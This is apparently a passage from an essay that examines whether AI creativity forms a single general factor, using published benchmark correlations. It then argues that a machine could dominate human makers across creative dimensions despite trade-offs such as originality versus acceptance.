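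Unlike these studies, *AGC-Bench* (Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on creative work. It collects 67 published creativity tests in six domains: brainstorming, problem-solving, science and engineering, stories, figurative language, and humour.

| Analysis | Models | What the tests covered | Variation explained by one factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 general tests | 66% |
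| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 general tests | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 general tests | 90% |
| Beaty and colleagues | 83 | 6 creative domains | 81.5% |

All four figures are higher than the usual human range. The 81.5 percent for the six creative domains corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.78 between any two of them, so a model that writes better stories than other models usually writes better jokes and research proposals too. Beaty and colleagues gave the same five tasks to people and models in a smaller comparison and found that creativity was significantly more general in the models, although the best person still beat the best model.

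One reason for the high figures is that newer models are better at nearly everything, so scores on different tests rise together. When Krakauer removed the effect of release dates, the general factor's share fell from 90 to 77 percent. He also found that on four tests the share fell from 92 percent among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64 percent among those released since September 2024. He suggests that models are becoming more specialised, but the 64 percent figure comes from only four models, far too few to establish a trend.

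The creativity factor may also look stronger than it is. Each domain score averages many tests (20 for stories), which hides the peculiarities of individual tests. AI judges scored 24 of the tests, and their shared preferences could have raised the correlations. To check this, Beaty and colleagues separately analysed the tests scored by formula, and again found a single factor.

The creativity factor is related to general ability without being the same thing. Beaty and colleagues report that overall creativity had a correlation of 0.55 with a test of abstract reasoning and 0.62 with a test of general knowledge. The link is closest for writing. In *Evaluating LLM Creativity through Long-Tail Performance* (2026), the models that people rank highest for creative writing are mostly those they rank highest overall. Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026), in *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually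 Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, compared several creative tasks with the same knowledge test that Beaty's team used:

| Creative task | Correlation with general knowledge |
| --- | --- |
| Creative writing, judged by users | 0.87 |
| Creative writing, judged by an AI model | 0.77 |
| Stories with required elements | 0.47 |
| Combining unrelated concepts | 0.61 |
| Proposing scientific ideas | 0.18 |
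| Variety of answers, two tests | −0.59 and −0.32 |

Some of these correlations rest on only about 20 models, so the exact values are uncertain. But models with greater general ability tend to write better and give less varied answers, and their ability poorly predicts the quality of their scientific ideas. Most of the tests in Beaty's data score answers one at a time, so one factor can dominate there even if variety falls as that factor rises. Beaty and colleagues acknowledge that transformational creativity is harder to assess, and it may not follow the same factor.

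Even if a single factor explained all the differences in creativity within a sample, it would describe only the people or systems in that sample. Taller people tend to have longer arms, but an engineer can build a short robot with very long arms. A future system with a different design or training could likewise be brilliant in one creative domain and poor in another.

### Leading on every dimension

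The best reply to the objection is to compare makers by dominance, which doesn't require a single scale. One maker dominates another if it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. The dominant maker ranks higher however we weight the dimensions, as long as each has some weight. We don't need a common unit for originality and craft, because we never compare one with the other.

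Suppose critics score three makers from 0 to 10 on originality, craft and range:

| Maker | Originality | Craft | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| B | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| C | 9 | 4 | 5 |

A scores at least as high as B on every criterion, so no choice of weights can put B ahead. The order of B and C depends on the weights. If originality counts for 60 percent and the other two criteria for 20 percent each, C beats B by 7.2 to 5.8. If craft counts for 60 percent instead, B beats C by 6.6 to 5.2.

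A does not dominate C, since C is more original. But A scores higher under both of those weightings, by 8.0 to 7.2 and by 8.4 to 5.2. If craft and range count equally, C overtakes A only when originality makes up more than about 78 percent of the total weight. So people with different priorities could agree that A is the more creative maker without agreeing on a scale.

Dominance over all humans is still a very demanding standard, because the machine has to match the best person on every dimension. Neither Bach nor Newton dominates the other, for example, and a machine that dominated both would have to be at least as good as Bach at music and as Newton at physics. Critics can also make the test harder by dividing the dimensions more finely. If a machine has a 97 percent chance of matching the best human on each of 30 dimensions, and the chances are independent, it has only about a 40 percent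 chance of doing so on all of them. A general factor would improve the odds, since success on one dimension would make success on the others more likely.

No current system comes close to excelling at every kind of creative work. In Beaty's comparison, Kimi K2.5 led in problem-solving but was not among the top five models in any other domain, and a version of Claude Opus 4.6 led in figurative language but not overall. Models can also choose experiments well but judge research proposals poorly.

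Kevin Kelly's argument about trade-offs does not show that a superintelligence would fail in the same way. Trade-offs limit a maker that already uses its resources as well as possible, but one that could use them better, or has far more of them, can improve on everything at once. A commenter on *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* similarly argues that an AI could improve itself on several variables together. A large general machine might be worse than a specialised machine in each domain and still be better than every person in all of them.

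Kevin Kelly compares minds to physical machines, which as a class outdo people at running, lifting and cutting, though no single machine beats an average person at everything. He is right about the machines, but a forklift cannot turn into a racing car when needed, whereas a software system can call on a specialised program for each task, much as a person uses a calculator. Counting the result as one mind or many affects whether it meets Bostrom's definition, but makes little difference to what the system can create.

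### Dimensions that conflict

Dominance would be impossible if every possible maker had to do worse on one dimension to do better on another. The most plausible example is a trade-off between originality and acceptance. A work that breaks rules people care about will probably please fewer of them at first, as Schoenberg's music did, so perhaps no work can be both the most original and the most popular of its time.

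The conflict between originality and acceptance applies to a single work, but the claim is about makers. A composer can write a strange quartet one year and a popular song the next. A machine facing the same trade-off as humans would still be ahead if, for any human work, it could make one that was equally original and more widely liked, or equally liked and more original. Acceptance may also be the wrong thing to measure. If we instead measure whether people value a work after knowing it for years, the conflict with originality is much weaker.

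Krakauer found negative correlations between AI abilities, but they do not show that getting better at one thing makes a model worse at another. After he removed the general factor from his five tests, seven of the ten correlations between them became negative, with an average of −0.24. The arithmetic alone would produce almost exactly this result. If five tests contribute equally to a factor, what remains of each model's scores after its removal must add up to zero, so a model that is above average on some tests has to be below average on others. With equal variances, the average correlation is then −1/4.

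The conflict between quality and variety has better support. Schapiro and colleagues compared five models before and after training as assistants. The training raised their average score on the divergent association task from 77.4 to 81.4, but it also made their lists more alike, with the number of different words across 40 lists falling from 296 to 97. Yet researchers have restored much of the variety in stories by undoing part of this training without ruining them, so the conflict seems to come from a training method rather than from creativity.

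Some conflicts are harder to remove. A mind that has read every novel cannot write as someone who has read none, and ignorance of a tradition occasionally helps people break with it. A developer could train a separate system on fewer books, much as AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games, but that would be a different writer. Even more clearly, a machine cannot give a survivor's testimony about events it did not live through. If such dimensions count as part of creativity, no machine will surpass every human on every dimension, however intelligent it is. It could still lead on nearly all the others, and then only someone who gave the exceptions enormous weight would rank a person above it.
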